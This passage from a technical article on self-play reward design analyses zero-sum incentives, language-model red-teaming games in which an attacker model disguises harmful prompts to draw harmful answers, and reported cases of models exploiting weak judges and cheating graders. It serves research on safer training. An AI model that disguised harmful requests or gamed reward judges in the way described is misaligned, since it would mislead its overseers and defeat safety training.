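|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 900 |

Some of the shaping terms already cancel between the two sides. In one contest, where a runner tries to get past a blocker, the runner loses reward in proportion to its distance from the goal and the blocker gains the same amount. In the shootout, the kicker and defender have opposite rewards for the ball's distance from the goal. The rewards for standing don't cancel, because both players can stand at once.

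Removing the shaping didn't make every contest zero-sum. When two agents race toward goals on opposite sides of the field, both receive −1,000 if neither arrives, and two wrestlers who draw also receive −1,000 each. In the shootout, a successful defender gets an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for staying on its feet, and neither bonus is subtracted from the kicker's reward. Bansal and colleagues added these two rewards to make the defending look more realistic, and didn't phase them out.

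In the shootout, as in wrestling, agents that kept the shaping reward throughout training lost clearly to agents trained with the phase-out, even though they also received the full reward for the result. The defenders learned to stay standing but not to defend, and the kickers carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it. A defender that values standing more than saving goals would behave the same way against any kicker, so these failures don't show that the opponents were cooperating.

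### Evolving the reward

Jaderberg and colleagues also used dense rewards for Capture the Flag, but set their sizes during training. Each of the 30 agents had its own weights for 13 events, such as capturing a flag or being tagged. Reinforcement learning trained each agent's policy to maximize the weighted reward from these events, while a slower process selected the weights by how often the agent's team won.

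To do this, the system regularly compares pairs of agents, using their past matches to estimate how often a team made up of one would beat a team made up of the other. An agent that does badly in the comparison copies the stronger agent's policy, reward weights and learning settings. Each copied reward weight then has a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. The agent plays 1,000 more games before its reward weights can change again.

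The weights start out positive for events that help the agent's team and negative for events that help its opponents. If all the weights had the same size, the four players' rewards for any event would sum to zero. For example, when a team captured a flag, its two players would each gain 1 and their opponents would each lose 1. But the starting sizes are random and the agents' weights evolve separately, so the rewards generally don't sum to zero during training. Changes of 20% never reverse a weight's sign, and it takes 11 successive 20% cuts to reduce a weight from 1 to below 0.1.

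Even if the inner rewards give opponents a shared interest, selection works against agents that act on it. An agent that trades flags with its opponents tends to lose to one that tries to win, and then copies the winner's policy and weights. But selection only compares agents within the population. If all 30 agents traded flags, none would be at a disadvantage until one of them began playing to win.

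The full method produced agents that won more often than strong human players. Two professional game testers, playing as a team against two of the agents, won only 25% of games on randomly generated maps after twelve hours of practice. Agents trained by ordinary self-play with the default points levelled off below strong human players. The full method also uses a different network and trains a population instead of using ordinary self-play, so the evolved rewards may account for only part of the improvement. The failure of the agents rewarded only for winning is weak evidence that Capture the Flag needs dense rewards, because the discount factor of 0.99 had removed almost all of their reward.

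## Extra rewards in language-model red-teaming and question-setting games

In Capture the Flag, the game engine decides which team has won, but when one language model tries to provoke another into a harmful answer, or sets it a question, a third model usually has to judge the result. Designers often add rewards for well-formed text or good questions. Both sides can collect these at once, so the game may no longer be zero-sum. The Self-RedTeam paper interprets its extra rewards as constraints on a game that is still zero-sum. The Language Self-Play paper instead deliberately gives both sides an extra reward and accepts that the game is no longer zero-sum.

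### The rewards in Self-RedTeam

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trains one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or benign seed prompt. It should disguise a harmful request without changing its aim, or make a benign request look suspicious while keeping it innocent. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. The WildGuard classifier then predicts whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

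The defender gains r_harm for a harmless answer and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains r_refusal for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of both amounts. If r_harm and r_refusal are both 1, the payoffs are as follows.

| Prompt | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
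| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | 2 |
| Benign | Harmless and helpful | 2 | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful | 0 | 0 |

The other rewards don't cancel. Each role gains r_format if its output correctly separates private reasoning from the public answer, and loses it otherwise. The attacker alone gains r_revision if WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, and loses it if the labels differ. Each role's return also includes a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. The seat total is therefore

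F_A + F_D + V_A − 0.01(K_A + K_D),

where F_A and F_D are the two format rewards, V_A is the revision reward, and K_A and K_D are the log-probability ratios, log(π/ρ), summed over each role's tokens.

The attacker and defender have little to gain by cooperating over these terms. The defender moves last, so it can't affect the attacker's extra rewards. The attacker's prompt can affect F_D and K_D, so the total can fail the separability test, but the attacker receives neither term.

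### The safety theorem

Self-RedTeam proves that in a simpler game without extra rewards, a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sends. In this game, the defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, with 0 for a plain refusal. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's reward.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender's equilibrium policy gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker that always sent this prompt would reduce the defender's reward to −1, and the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium reward is −1. But a defender that refused everything would get at least 0, so the supposed equilibrium policy is not a best response.

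This argument assumes that the defender's answer to each prompt is fixed. A language model draws its answers at random, so the argument guarantees only an average reward of at least 0 on every prompt. If the safe answers to a prompt score 1, the defender could answer it unsafely up to half the time and still average at least 0. The actual training rewards remove this problem. In the table above, the defender's best result is 2 for both kinds of prompt, so the attacker gains by switching to any prompt that the defender sometimes gets wrong.

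### Extra rewards as constraints

In an appendix, the researchers relate the theorem to the game they train by interpreting the format and revision rewards as constraints on each role's policy. The attacker, for example, must use the right format and still be able to produce benign prompts. The payoff is then zero-sum, and the theorem applies to the policies that satisfy the constraints. Enforcing the constraints exactly on a neural network is infeasible, so training uses penalties of weight λ instead.

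The proof works only if the attacker gains by switching to any prompt that draws an unsafe answer. With finite penalties, the attacker can lose more than it gains by switching. For example, suppose the seed is harmful and the defender refuses every prompt that WildGuard labels harmful, but gives a harmful answer to one disguised prompt that WildGuard labels benign. Let r_revision be 1.5 and the other amounts be 1.

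| Attacker's prompt | Game payoff | Format | Revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, which the defender refuses | −2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Disguised prompt, which draws a harmful answer | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The disguised prompt raises the attacker's game payoff by 2 but lowers its revision reward by 3, so the attacker earns a higher total reward by continuing to send attacks that fail. The defender never receives the disguised prompt, so changing its answer would not raise its payoff. If every seed were harmful, this would be an equilibrium with an unsafe defender.

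Self-RedTeam partly avoids this problem because half of its seeds are benign. The revision reward compares only the labels of the seed and the prompt, not their subjects, although the attacker is instructed to stay on topic. The attacker can therefore send the disguised prompt in response to a benign seed, for a total of 0 + 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. A reward that also depended on the subject could remove this option.

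The KL penalty can deter the attacker from using an effective prompt, whatever the seed. If the prompt is 100 tokens long and the reference policy gives each token a probability of 5%, always sending it would incur a penalty of about 0.01 · 100 · log 20, or 3.0, but raise the game payoff by only 2. If each token had a probability of 20%, the penalty would be about 1.6 and the attack would be worthwhile. At equilibrium, the defender can therefore remain unsafe on prompts that the reference policy is very unlikely to write.

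To address the problem of finite penalties, the researchers argue that the game approaches the constrained one as λ grows, with a bounded error once λ is large enough. This argument applies to the format and revision rewards but not to the KL penalty, which they don't treat as a constraint. A larger KL weight would make the problem worse because it would keep both roles closer to the reference policy.

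The constrained version of the proof also needs a small fix, because one constraint forbids the defender from refusing benign prompts, which rules out the defender that refuses everything. The proof can instead use a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones safely.

### How safe the trained defender was

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* reports large improvements, but not the complete safety described in the theorem. The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Both trained versions also received supervised fine-tuning to preserve their conversational ability.

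| Measure | Original model | Defender trained on fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

During training, the share of harmless answers stabilized near 100%. The researchers take this as a sign that the penalties were strong enough to bring the defender close to the constrained game's equilibrium, but the share would also be high if the attacker were avoiding prompts that work. The attacks in the table are a better test because they come from outside the training game, and more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded.

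Another experiment suggests that the revision reward was too small to act as a strict constraint. When the researchers trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the share of rewritten prompts that kept the seed's label fell markedly. The attacker was often better off giving up the revision reward to win the game. The ablations vary the training partner and the use of private reasoning or supervised fine-tuning, so they don't measure the effect of the extra rewards.

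### Common interests between attacker and defender

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that a red-teaming game shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish. In their system, AdvGame, the defender should help with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. One score, C, measures how well an answer complies with the request, and another, D, measures how well it deflects. The defender's reward is D for a harmful request and C for a benign one, and the attacker's reward is the other score.

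| Answer to a harmful request | Defender, D | Attacker if zero-sum, −D | Attacker in AdvGame, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum version, gibberish earns the attacker as much as harmful help. In AdvGame it earns the attacker less, and the two players' rewards, C + D, add up to 1 for either meaningful answer and 0 for gibberish. The players therefore share an interest in keeping the answer meaningful, though their rewards still conflict over what it contains. Both could also gain from an answer that the judge rates highly on both scores.

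The objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam. If WildGuard labels the defender's gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the defender gets 0 instead of 2 on a harmful prompt, so the attacker gains by provoking gibberish. On a benign prompt, the defender still gets 2.

AdvGame also makes the constraint on the attacker strict. Its judge compares attacks in pairs, and an attack that changes the meaning of the original request always loses to one that doesn't, which has the same effect as an infinite penalty. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule in *GPT-Red* to train OpenAI's red-teaming agent. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0, however much damage it would have done.

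On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against AdvGame's defender and 41.1% against Self-RedTeam's. Much of this difference may come from AdvGame's training method, which uses comparisons between pairs of answers. Attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time against a version of AdvGame trained on individual scores, as Self-RedTeam is. That version still differed from Self-RedTeam in using separate models for attacker and defender as well as different rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the zero-sum game.

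*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also adds separate rewards for each role but leaves the attacker and defender with almost no common interest. For a harmful request, the attacker gets a score A for how far the answer serves the harmful aim, and the defender gets 1 − A. The attacker also gets a score for the quality of its prompt, and the defender gets a helpfulness score on benign requests that come from a dataset rather than from the attacker. When each attack is a single message, each extra reward depends on only one role's policy, so the terms pass the separability test. In a longer conversation, the defender's replies affect the attacker's later prompts and thus the prompt-quality score.

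Their ablations keep all these rewards and remove other parts of the training method. The full method normalizes each reward separately before combining them. One ablation used a weighted sum instead, which raised the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 21.8% to 30.4%, but results varied widely between runs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, replace the contest with what they call a positive-sum game, in which one model answers a request and another suggests improvements. The answering model gets 1 for an answer that is neither unsafe nor an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's main reward is the new answer's score minus the old one's, so both models gain when a bad answer becomes a good one.

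This could lead the models to start with a bad answer and then fix it, which would benefit the feedback model. But the answering model also trains on its first drafts and gets 0 for a bad one, so it has no incentive to write one. After training, the rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and the rate of unnecessary refusals on OR-Bench fell from 45.3% to 9.9%.

### Language Self-Play

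In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both a challenger, which writes a question, and a solver, which gives several answers. A reward model scores the answers. The solver's average reward is the average score, V, and the challenger's is −V, so the challenger should look for questions that the solver answers badly. The loss for both roles also includes a KL penalty, which helps keep the challenger from writing meaningless text.

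Some of these zero-sum runs degenerated. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most questions in Python, even when code was clearly unhelpful. This was a failure of the reward model, whose errors the solver can exploit even in a zero-sum game.

Kuba and colleagues responded by adding a quality score. The reference model, a copy of the model from before training, rates each question and answer on seven yes-or-no criteria. Two concern the question, such as whether it is clear, and five concern the answer. If Q is the average score for a question, then

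solver's reward = V + Q

challenger's reward = −V + Q

seat total = 2Q.

Kuba and colleagues state that the game is no longer zero-sum, and report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. Subtracting Q from the challenger's reward would have kept the game zero-sum but rewarded the challenger for writing unclear questions.

The shared score also weakens the challenger's incentive to ask hard questions, because most of the criteria concern the answer. If a harder question lowered V by 1 and Q by 2, the challenger would gain 1 from V but lose 2 from Q, so it would do better to ask the easier question.

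Kuba and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured how often its answers beat the original model's on the AlpacaEval benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. They counted ties separately and took the original model's win rate against itself to be one third. One experiment started from the original model, and another started from a model already trained on the Alpaca instruction dataset.

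| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting from the Alpaca-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca data only | 40.9% | 40.9% (no further training) |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

In the first experiment, the quality score made a difference of 0.5 percentage points, or about 4 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. For two independent samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points. The result supports the claim that self-play did about as well as training on data, but not the claim that the quality score helped.

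The 3.1-point gap in the second experiment is better evidence, though it is still not much larger than the standard error. The gap amounts to about 25 answers, and the Vicuna questions, a conversational part of the benchmark, account for only 8 of them. The win rate on those 80 questions was 46.3% with the quality score and 36.3% without it.

Neither experiment directly tests whether the score prevents the failure it was added to fix. Kuba and colleagues saw the Python answers with an earlier reward model and used a more reliable one for these results.

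### Rewards for questions of the right difficulty

Other systems give the challenger and solver a common interest by rewarding the challenger for questions of medium difficulty. In *SCOPE* (2026), the challenger's reward is highest when the solver's average score is one half, and falls to zero when the score is 0 or 1. When the solver's average on a question is below one half, both roles gain as it rises toward one half. Above that level, further improvement helps the solver but lowers the challenger's reward.

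Rewarding a challenger for keeping the solver near a target success rate doesn't ensure that the solver learns anything. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a challenger whose reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time. It concludes that a sufficiently intelligent challenger would have several dominant strategies from which the solver would learn nothing useful.

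Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, keep the game closer to zero-sum. The solver's reward is its average score r from a judge, between 0 and 1. For a correctly formatted task, the challenger gets

max(0, 1 − r − p),

where p is a penalty for writing tasks with similar wording to others in the batch. Unless the challenger's reward reaches the minimum of 0, the seat total is 1 − p, which depends only on the challenger. A badly formatted task earns the challenger −1 − p. Chu and colleagues describe the game as "adversarial but not strictly zero-sum", but the extra terms give the two roles very little to gain together.

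Their ablations test the judge instead of these penalties. The full system also trains the judge on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. Freezing the judge lowered the average score by 1.66 points on tasks with checkable answers and by 4.44 points on open-ended ones. The two versions performed similarly for three rounds, then the frozen-judge version stopped improving.

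The training pairs weren't always reliable. In one type, the supposedly better answer came from splitting a task into parts and combining the results. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, rated that answer better only 21.1% of the time in the first round, but more than half the time from the fourth round on.

### Pleasing the same judge

A shared quality reward lets both players gain from the same judging error. In Language Self-Play, both roles benefit from any question and answer that the reference model scores too highly. In a zero-sum game, an error that helps one side hurts the other by the same amount, so the losing side has a reason to avoid it.

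The table compares the parts of each system's reward that don't cancel.

| System | Interest the roles share | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Almost none; each role earns its own extra rewards | Format check and WildGuard |
| AdvGame | Keeping the answer meaningful | Language model that compares two answers |
| Language Self-Play | Clear questions and good answers | Copy of the model from before training |
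| *J-Zero* | Almost none; the penalties apply to the challenger | Format check and a measure of text overlap |

Kuba and colleagues found that self-play lowered their model's results on Koala, a part of AlpacaEval based on questions from chatbot users. They think this is probably because their method favours questions in a structured style. This may be a side effect of the shared score, since the reference model's criteria reward clear structure in both questions and answers, so both roles would gain from that style.

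Judges can have other biases that the models learn to exploit. The judge in *SCOPE* is also a frozen copy of the starting model, and it tends to give longer answers higher scores. Without a length control, the solver's answers kept getting longer. In exploratory experiments for *SPELL* (2025), the model writing the questions kept asking similar, trivial ones, which raised the other model's success rate. *SPELL* gave the question writer a memory of past questions and told it to write new and harder ones.

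Higher rewards for both sides can therefore be a warning sign. Paulus and colleagues replaced AdvGame's comparisons with a judge that scored each answer separately. The attacker and defender both earned higher rewards, but WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% with comparisons. Paulus and colleagues caution that the rewards aren't directly comparable because they came from different judges. They suspect that a judge that saw only one answer at a time was easier for the models to exploit.

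## Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

Both seats' rewards can rise because the models are exploiting a weak judge, because every turn adds a bonus, or because the models have learned to make valid moves. The last of these needs no repair, so a designer should find the cause before changing the rewards, and check afterwards that the change had the intended effect.

### Choosing a repair

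If the added terms pass the separability test on paper, the designer can keep them. They may still move the equilibrium, as the bonus of 1.5 for waiting did in the attack-or-wait game, so they should be small compared with the difference between a win and a draw. If a term fails the test, the designer can work down the table and use the first repair whose entry in the last column fits the case.

| Repair | What it preserves | Cost | Prefer it when |
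|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the term | The best responses of some zero-sum game | The equilibrium may move | The term separates and is small |
| Subtract it from the other seat | A constant total | Each seat gains by lowering the other's term, and equal terms cancel | Each seat mostly controls its own term |
| Rewrite it as a potential | The original equilibria | Needs a score for every state and correct handling of final states | It rewards progress toward a win |
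| Reweight it by the opponent's probability of allowing the position | Separability | Very noisy at rarely reached positions | The game is small enough to compute the probabilities |
| Move it from the reward to the loss | Zero-sum returns | The policy is still biased, and actions get no credit for later effects | It is an entropy or KL term |
| Anneal it | The original game, once the weight is zero | Early habits may persist | Only early training needs it |
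| Turn it into a hard rule | A zero-sum payoff | No partial credit for near misses | The requirement has a yes-or-no answer |
| Keep it on purpose | A goal that both seats should share | The worst-case guarantee is lost | Winning alone would reward something useless, such as gibberish |

Annealing can take effect late. In the end-or-continue game, always passing remained an equilibrium until the bonus per turn fell below about 0.008. A bonus lowered linearly from 0.05 to zero over 500 iterations crosses that threshold only at about iteration 420. Training then needs to continue long enough for the players to learn to end the game.

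A hard rule also needs a result for the player that breaks it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agent training in which a grader sets the reward to zero for any attempt that it confirms as cheating. In a game where a loss scores −1, a player about to lose would gain by breaking a rule if the violation scored zero. Scoring the violation as a loss, with −1 for the offender and 1 for the opponent, removes this incentive and keeps the game zero-sum. However, it also gives the opponent a reason to provoke violations, for instance by writing confusing messages.

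When one role sets tasks for the other, the rule can apply to the tasks instead. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a gate controls which of the Proposer's tasks enter the training pool. The designer can then require valid tasks without rewarding validity.

A shared goal can also make training harder. In *Search Self-play* (2025), one role writes questions for the other to answer by searching. The question writer receives 1 minus the solver's average score, so the two average rewards sum to 1. The roles also have to cooperate, because the solver should be able to answer each question when given retrieved documents. *Search Self-play* reports that optimising the competitive and cooperative objectives together was inefficient. A designer who deliberately keeps a shared reward should therefore compare it with a hard rule that serves the same goal.

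### Logging the seat total

The simplest check is to log the total return across seats for every episode, at the point where the update uses the returns, with a separate column for each term. If the total has zero variance, the game is constant-sum for the policies that produced those episodes, but other policies might still change the total. For example, if each turn gives a bonus and every game currently runs to a 50-turn limit, the total is constant, but ending a game early would lower it. The auditor should therefore also log games between random players and between early and late checkpoints (saved copies of the model).

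A total that varies doesn't prove that the players' incentives have changed. For example, a bonus that depends only on the cards dealt varies from game to game, but neither player can influence it.

### The crossed test

An auditor can apply the four-policy check from the section on separability to two checkpoints, A and B. If S(A, B) is the mean seat total when A plays seat 1 and B plays seat 2, the crossed difference is

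S(A, A) − S(A, B) − S(B, A) + S(B, B).

If the two seats are interchangeable, S(A, B) equals S(B, A), so three pairings are enough.

The table gives invented results for three checkpoints, with 400 games per pairing.

| Seat 1 | Early in seat 2 | Middle in seat 2 | Late in seat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Late | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

For the early and late checkpoints, the crossed difference is 0.50 − 0.60 − 0.60 + 1.00 = 0.30. If the seat total has a per-game standard deviation of 0.8, each 400-game mean has a standard error of 0.8/√400 = 0.04. The difference combines four independent means, so its standard error is 0.04 · √4 = 0.08. The 95% interval, about 0.14 to 0.46, excludes zero, so the total doesn't separate.

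For the early and middle checkpoints, the difference is 0.50 − 0.55 − 0.55 + 0.60 = 0. An auditor who tested only this pair would have missed the problem. Perhaps neither checkpoint had learned to prolong the game, so their games couldn't show that players earn more when both prolong play.

Checkpoints that play very differently from each other make a better test. The auditor can also train an extra policy to maximise the seat total, with the game payoff removed, and include it among the checkpoints. This policy shows how much the seats could gain together, even if ordinary training hasn't found such a policy yet. In a similar Pong experiment by Burda and colleagues, one learner controlled both paddles with curiosity as its only reward.

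Using the same random seeds for all four pairings can reduce the noise, since a deal that produces a long game in one pairing may also produce one in the others. The four means are then no longer independent, so the auditor should compute the crossed difference for each seed and find the standard error of those differences.

With many checkpoints, a version of the test that uses averages is quicker than comparing every pair. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016) prove it in *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games*. From each cell of the table, the auditor subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds the mean of the whole table. If the total separates, every cell becomes 0. The late–late cell above becomes 1.00 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.63 = 0.13. With ten checkpoints, the auditor checks 100 cells instead of 2,025 combinations of two checkpoints for each seat.

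The remainders also measure the size of the shared interest. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) proves that any two-player game splits in exactly one way into two games. One is equivalent to a zero-sum game, and the other always gives both players the same payoff, which averages zero in every row and column. This common payoff is half the remainder, or about 0.07 for each seat in the late–late cell. An auditor can compare it with the payoff of 1 for a win.

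A nonzero result can come from a difference in scale alone, such as doubled payoffs for one seat, and then it doesn't indicate a shared interest. *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2019) studies games that become zero-sum after this kind of rescaling. To check, the auditor computes the crossed difference separately for each seat's return. If seat 1's is 0.4 and seat 2's is −0.8, halving seat 2's return would make them cancel. If scale is the only cause, the same factor should work for every other pair of checkpoints. If the two differences have the same sign, no positive factor can make them cancel.

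### Checking behaviour

A shared interest doesn't necessarily affect play. The bonus of 0.3 for waiting together failed the separability test but left attacking as the only equilibrium. The auditor therefore also needs to measure what the players do.

Game length and the draw rate are the easiest measures to collect, and the logs usually contain both. Win rates need more care. Li and colleagues compared models trained on their generated games with models trained on three hand-written games. The models played against a fixed language model on 54 game variants that neither group had trained on, with 20 games from each seat on every variant. The table gives the share of best-of-three series won.

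| Training games | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three hand-written games | 26.7% | 33.5% |
| Generated games | 39.7% | 42.5% |

The model trained on generated games was 13 points ahead before self-play and 9 points ahead after it. A win rate after training is therefore weak evidence about the effect of self-play unless the auditor also measures the starting model. The model trained on hand-written games lost a quarter of its games on grid boards by choosing an occupied square or exceeding the token limit. The auditor should count such losses separately, because better formatting alone could raise the win rate.

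Playing both seats matters because one seat may have a large advantage. Rudolph and colleagues calculate that the first player always wins at equilibrium in their 3×3 version of Hex with hidden moves. Results against one opponent also may not carry over to another. In that game, two specialised algorithms lost to magnetic mirror descent, PSRO with an average return of −0.29 and ESCHER with −0.52. Despite that gap, PSRO's average return against ESCHER was only 0.03.

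Measuring exploitability avoids having to choose an opponent to test the policy against. Rudolph and colleagues' program computes it exactly for their five games in about 30 to 90 seconds. In larger games, the auditor can freeze the policy and train a new opponent against it, rewarding the opponent only for the game's result. The opponent's gain over the equilibrium return for its seat is a lower bound on what a best response could gain. If the opponent gains nothing, the policy could still be exploitable, because the opponent may have trained badly.

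The most direct test of a suspected term is to rerun training from the same starting model with the term's weight halved and with it set to zero, using several random seeds for each. Halving the weight might not change game length at all in the end-or-continue game, because always passing is an equilibrium with a bonus of either 0.05 or 0.025. Setting the weight to zero removes the incentive, but it can cause other failures if training depended on the term. For an entropy bonus, moving it to the loss is a better comparison, because removing it could make the policy collapse.

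| Pattern | Possible cause in the reward | Innocent cause | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games get longer | A bonus on every turn | Fewer invalid moves or better defence | Rerun with no bonus and compare models of similar strength |
| Draws increase | A bonus for long games, or more weight on avoiding damage than causing it | Good play leads to a draw | Look at each game separately and compare with expert or computer play |
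| Both returns rise but the win rate against a frozen opponent doesn't | A shared bonus or a judging error | Both seats are still learning the format | Log each term and the share of valid replies |
| The seat total falls | A time penalty that makes players resign | The KL penalty grows as the model learns | Log the KL penalty separately and count resignations |
| Some runs settle on long games and others on short ones | Several equilibria | Some runs have trained less well | Train for longer and pair policies from different runs |
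| Exploitability levels off above zero | An entropy or KL term | Training is unfinished or the policies are cycling | Lower the weight in one copy of the run and leave it unchanged in another |

*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* helps explain the fifth pattern. If a two-player game with finitely many strategies is equivalent to a zero-sum game, it usually has only one equilibrium. If it has more than one, any mixture of two of them is also an equilibrium. Two clearly separate equilibria therefore suggest that the players have a shared interest.

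### Auditing the judge

When a model judges the results, these checks also need an outside measure of quality, because both players could get higher scores from the judge without improving. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies self-play with judges that aren't given reference answers. Each round trains on 128 school mathematics questions, and the audit uses 1,319 separate questions with known answers. If the judge's score rose but the number of correct answers didn't, that would suggest the model has learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts.

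*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) tests reward models directly, using 150 labelled examples split equally among biases toward length, formatting and tone. Most models handled tone better than the other two. Giving the judges explicit scoring criteria made all of them significantly more robust. Someone auditing a run whose reward includes length and format terms could use a similar test, because a judge biased toward those features would reward them a second time.

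Auditing can also continue during training. *MiMo-V2.6* describes regular inspections of what its agents do, because a changing policy may find shortcuts that earlier tests missed. Cheating confirmed by the grader was scored as zero, and its logged share stayed below 2% throughout, but that figure excludes any cheating the grader didn't confirm. This kind of audit could also miss a shared interest between two players, because they can prolong a game without either doing anything that looks like cheating.

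### Draws and reward checks in GAMESMITH

Li and colleagues' draw rates show how much benign causes can matter. The table compares them over the first and last 20 of 200 training steps for four models.

| Model | Hand-written games | Generated games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.1% to 25.0% | 7.4% to 5.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5% to 30.7% | 4.3% to 14.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 12.7% to 29.4% | 3.6% to 11.8% |
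| GLM-4-9B | 9.9% to 30.7% | 2.7% to 11.1% |

The reward gives the players no shared reason to draw, and better play could explain the whole increase in draws on the hand-written games. If a third of the games were tic-tac-toe and no other game ended in a draw, perfect play would produce a draw rate of 33%.

On the generated games, the draw rate roughly tripled or quadrupled for three of the four models. Using a larger set of games therefore led to fewer draws, but the rate still rose during training. An auditor who saw only the overall rate could easily mistake either increase for cooperation.

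The rules alone can also produce draws. In one generated negotiation game, every available trade made at least one side worse off. Random players traded anyway, so tests with random play found nothing wrong. Score-maximising players never traded, and every game was a draw. Li and colleagues therefore added a test in which games between score-maximising players must have a winner at least 25% of the time.

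Their automatic check for zero-sum rewards can miss faults in a similar way. The researchers planted 30 faults in three games to test their whole set of checks. In three of the faulty versions, the code recorded the loser as the winner. The rewards still summed to zero, so these versions passed the zero-sum check. The only test that caught them compared each game with a second version that another model had written from the same rules.

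The check also covers only the game engine, so it misses the trainer's penalty for overlong responses. Running the same check on the returns used in the update would reveal the penalty.

### An invented audit

Suppose two copies of a language model play a text game that ends in a draw after each copy has taken 20 turns. Replies average 400 tokens, and the discount factor is 1. Each seat's return contains the four terms below. The last column shows each term's crossed difference between the checkpoints from steps 100 and 1,000, summed over both seats. The numbers are invented.

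| Term | Rule | Average per turn | Crossed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win reward | 1, 0 or −1 at the end | | 0 |
| KL charge | 0.001 times the reply's log-probability ratio | −0.02 | −0.24 |
| Format reward | 0.05 for a valid reply | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Length term | 0.1 · (1 − l/1000) for l tokens | 0.06 | 0.72 |

The added terms give each seat 0.09 per turn. A seat that wins on its eighth turn gets 1 + 8 · 0.09 = 1.72, but a draw after 20 turns gives both seats 20 · 0.09 = 1.80. The total reward therefore favors a long draw over a quick win for either seat.

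The auditor plays 500 games for each pairing. Games last 8 turns per seat when both players are from step 100, 18 when both are from step 1,000, and 10 when they are from different steps. Every extra turn per seat adds 0.18 to the seat total, so the crossed difference is

0.18 · (18 − 10 − 10 + 8) = 1.08.

If the seat total has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 2/√500, or about 0.09, so the result is far outside sampling error.

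Splitting the result by term helps the designer choose the order of repairs. The KL penalty discourages long games and partly offsets the other two terms, so moving it to the loss first would raise the net extra reward per turn from 0.09 to 0.11 and make the problem worse.

Between the two checkpoints, the draw rate rises from 12% to 71%, while the win rate against a frozen copy of the starting model stays near 60%. At both checkpoints, 99% of replies are valid, so learning the format can't explain the longer games.

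The designer reruns training with only the win reward in the return and the KL term in the loss. Games now average 9 turns per seat, draws fall to 15%, and the win rate against the frozen model reaches 70%. But replies grow to 900 tokens and only 96% are valid. The format and length terms had kept replies shorter and more often valid, so the designer replaces them instead of removing them.

An invalid reply now loses the game, so the player who made it gets −1 and the opponent gets 1. The code also calculates each seat's average reply length in tokens over the whole game, l1 and l2, then adds 0.1 · (l2 − l1)/1000 to seat 1's return and subtracts the same amount from seat 2's. If seat 1 averages 400 tokens and seat 2 averages 600, seat 1 gains 0.02 and seat 2 loses 0.02. Because the length term uses averages, a longer game no longer increases it. With replies limited to 2,000 tokens, the term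 can't exceed 0.2, so a win is always worth more than a draw.

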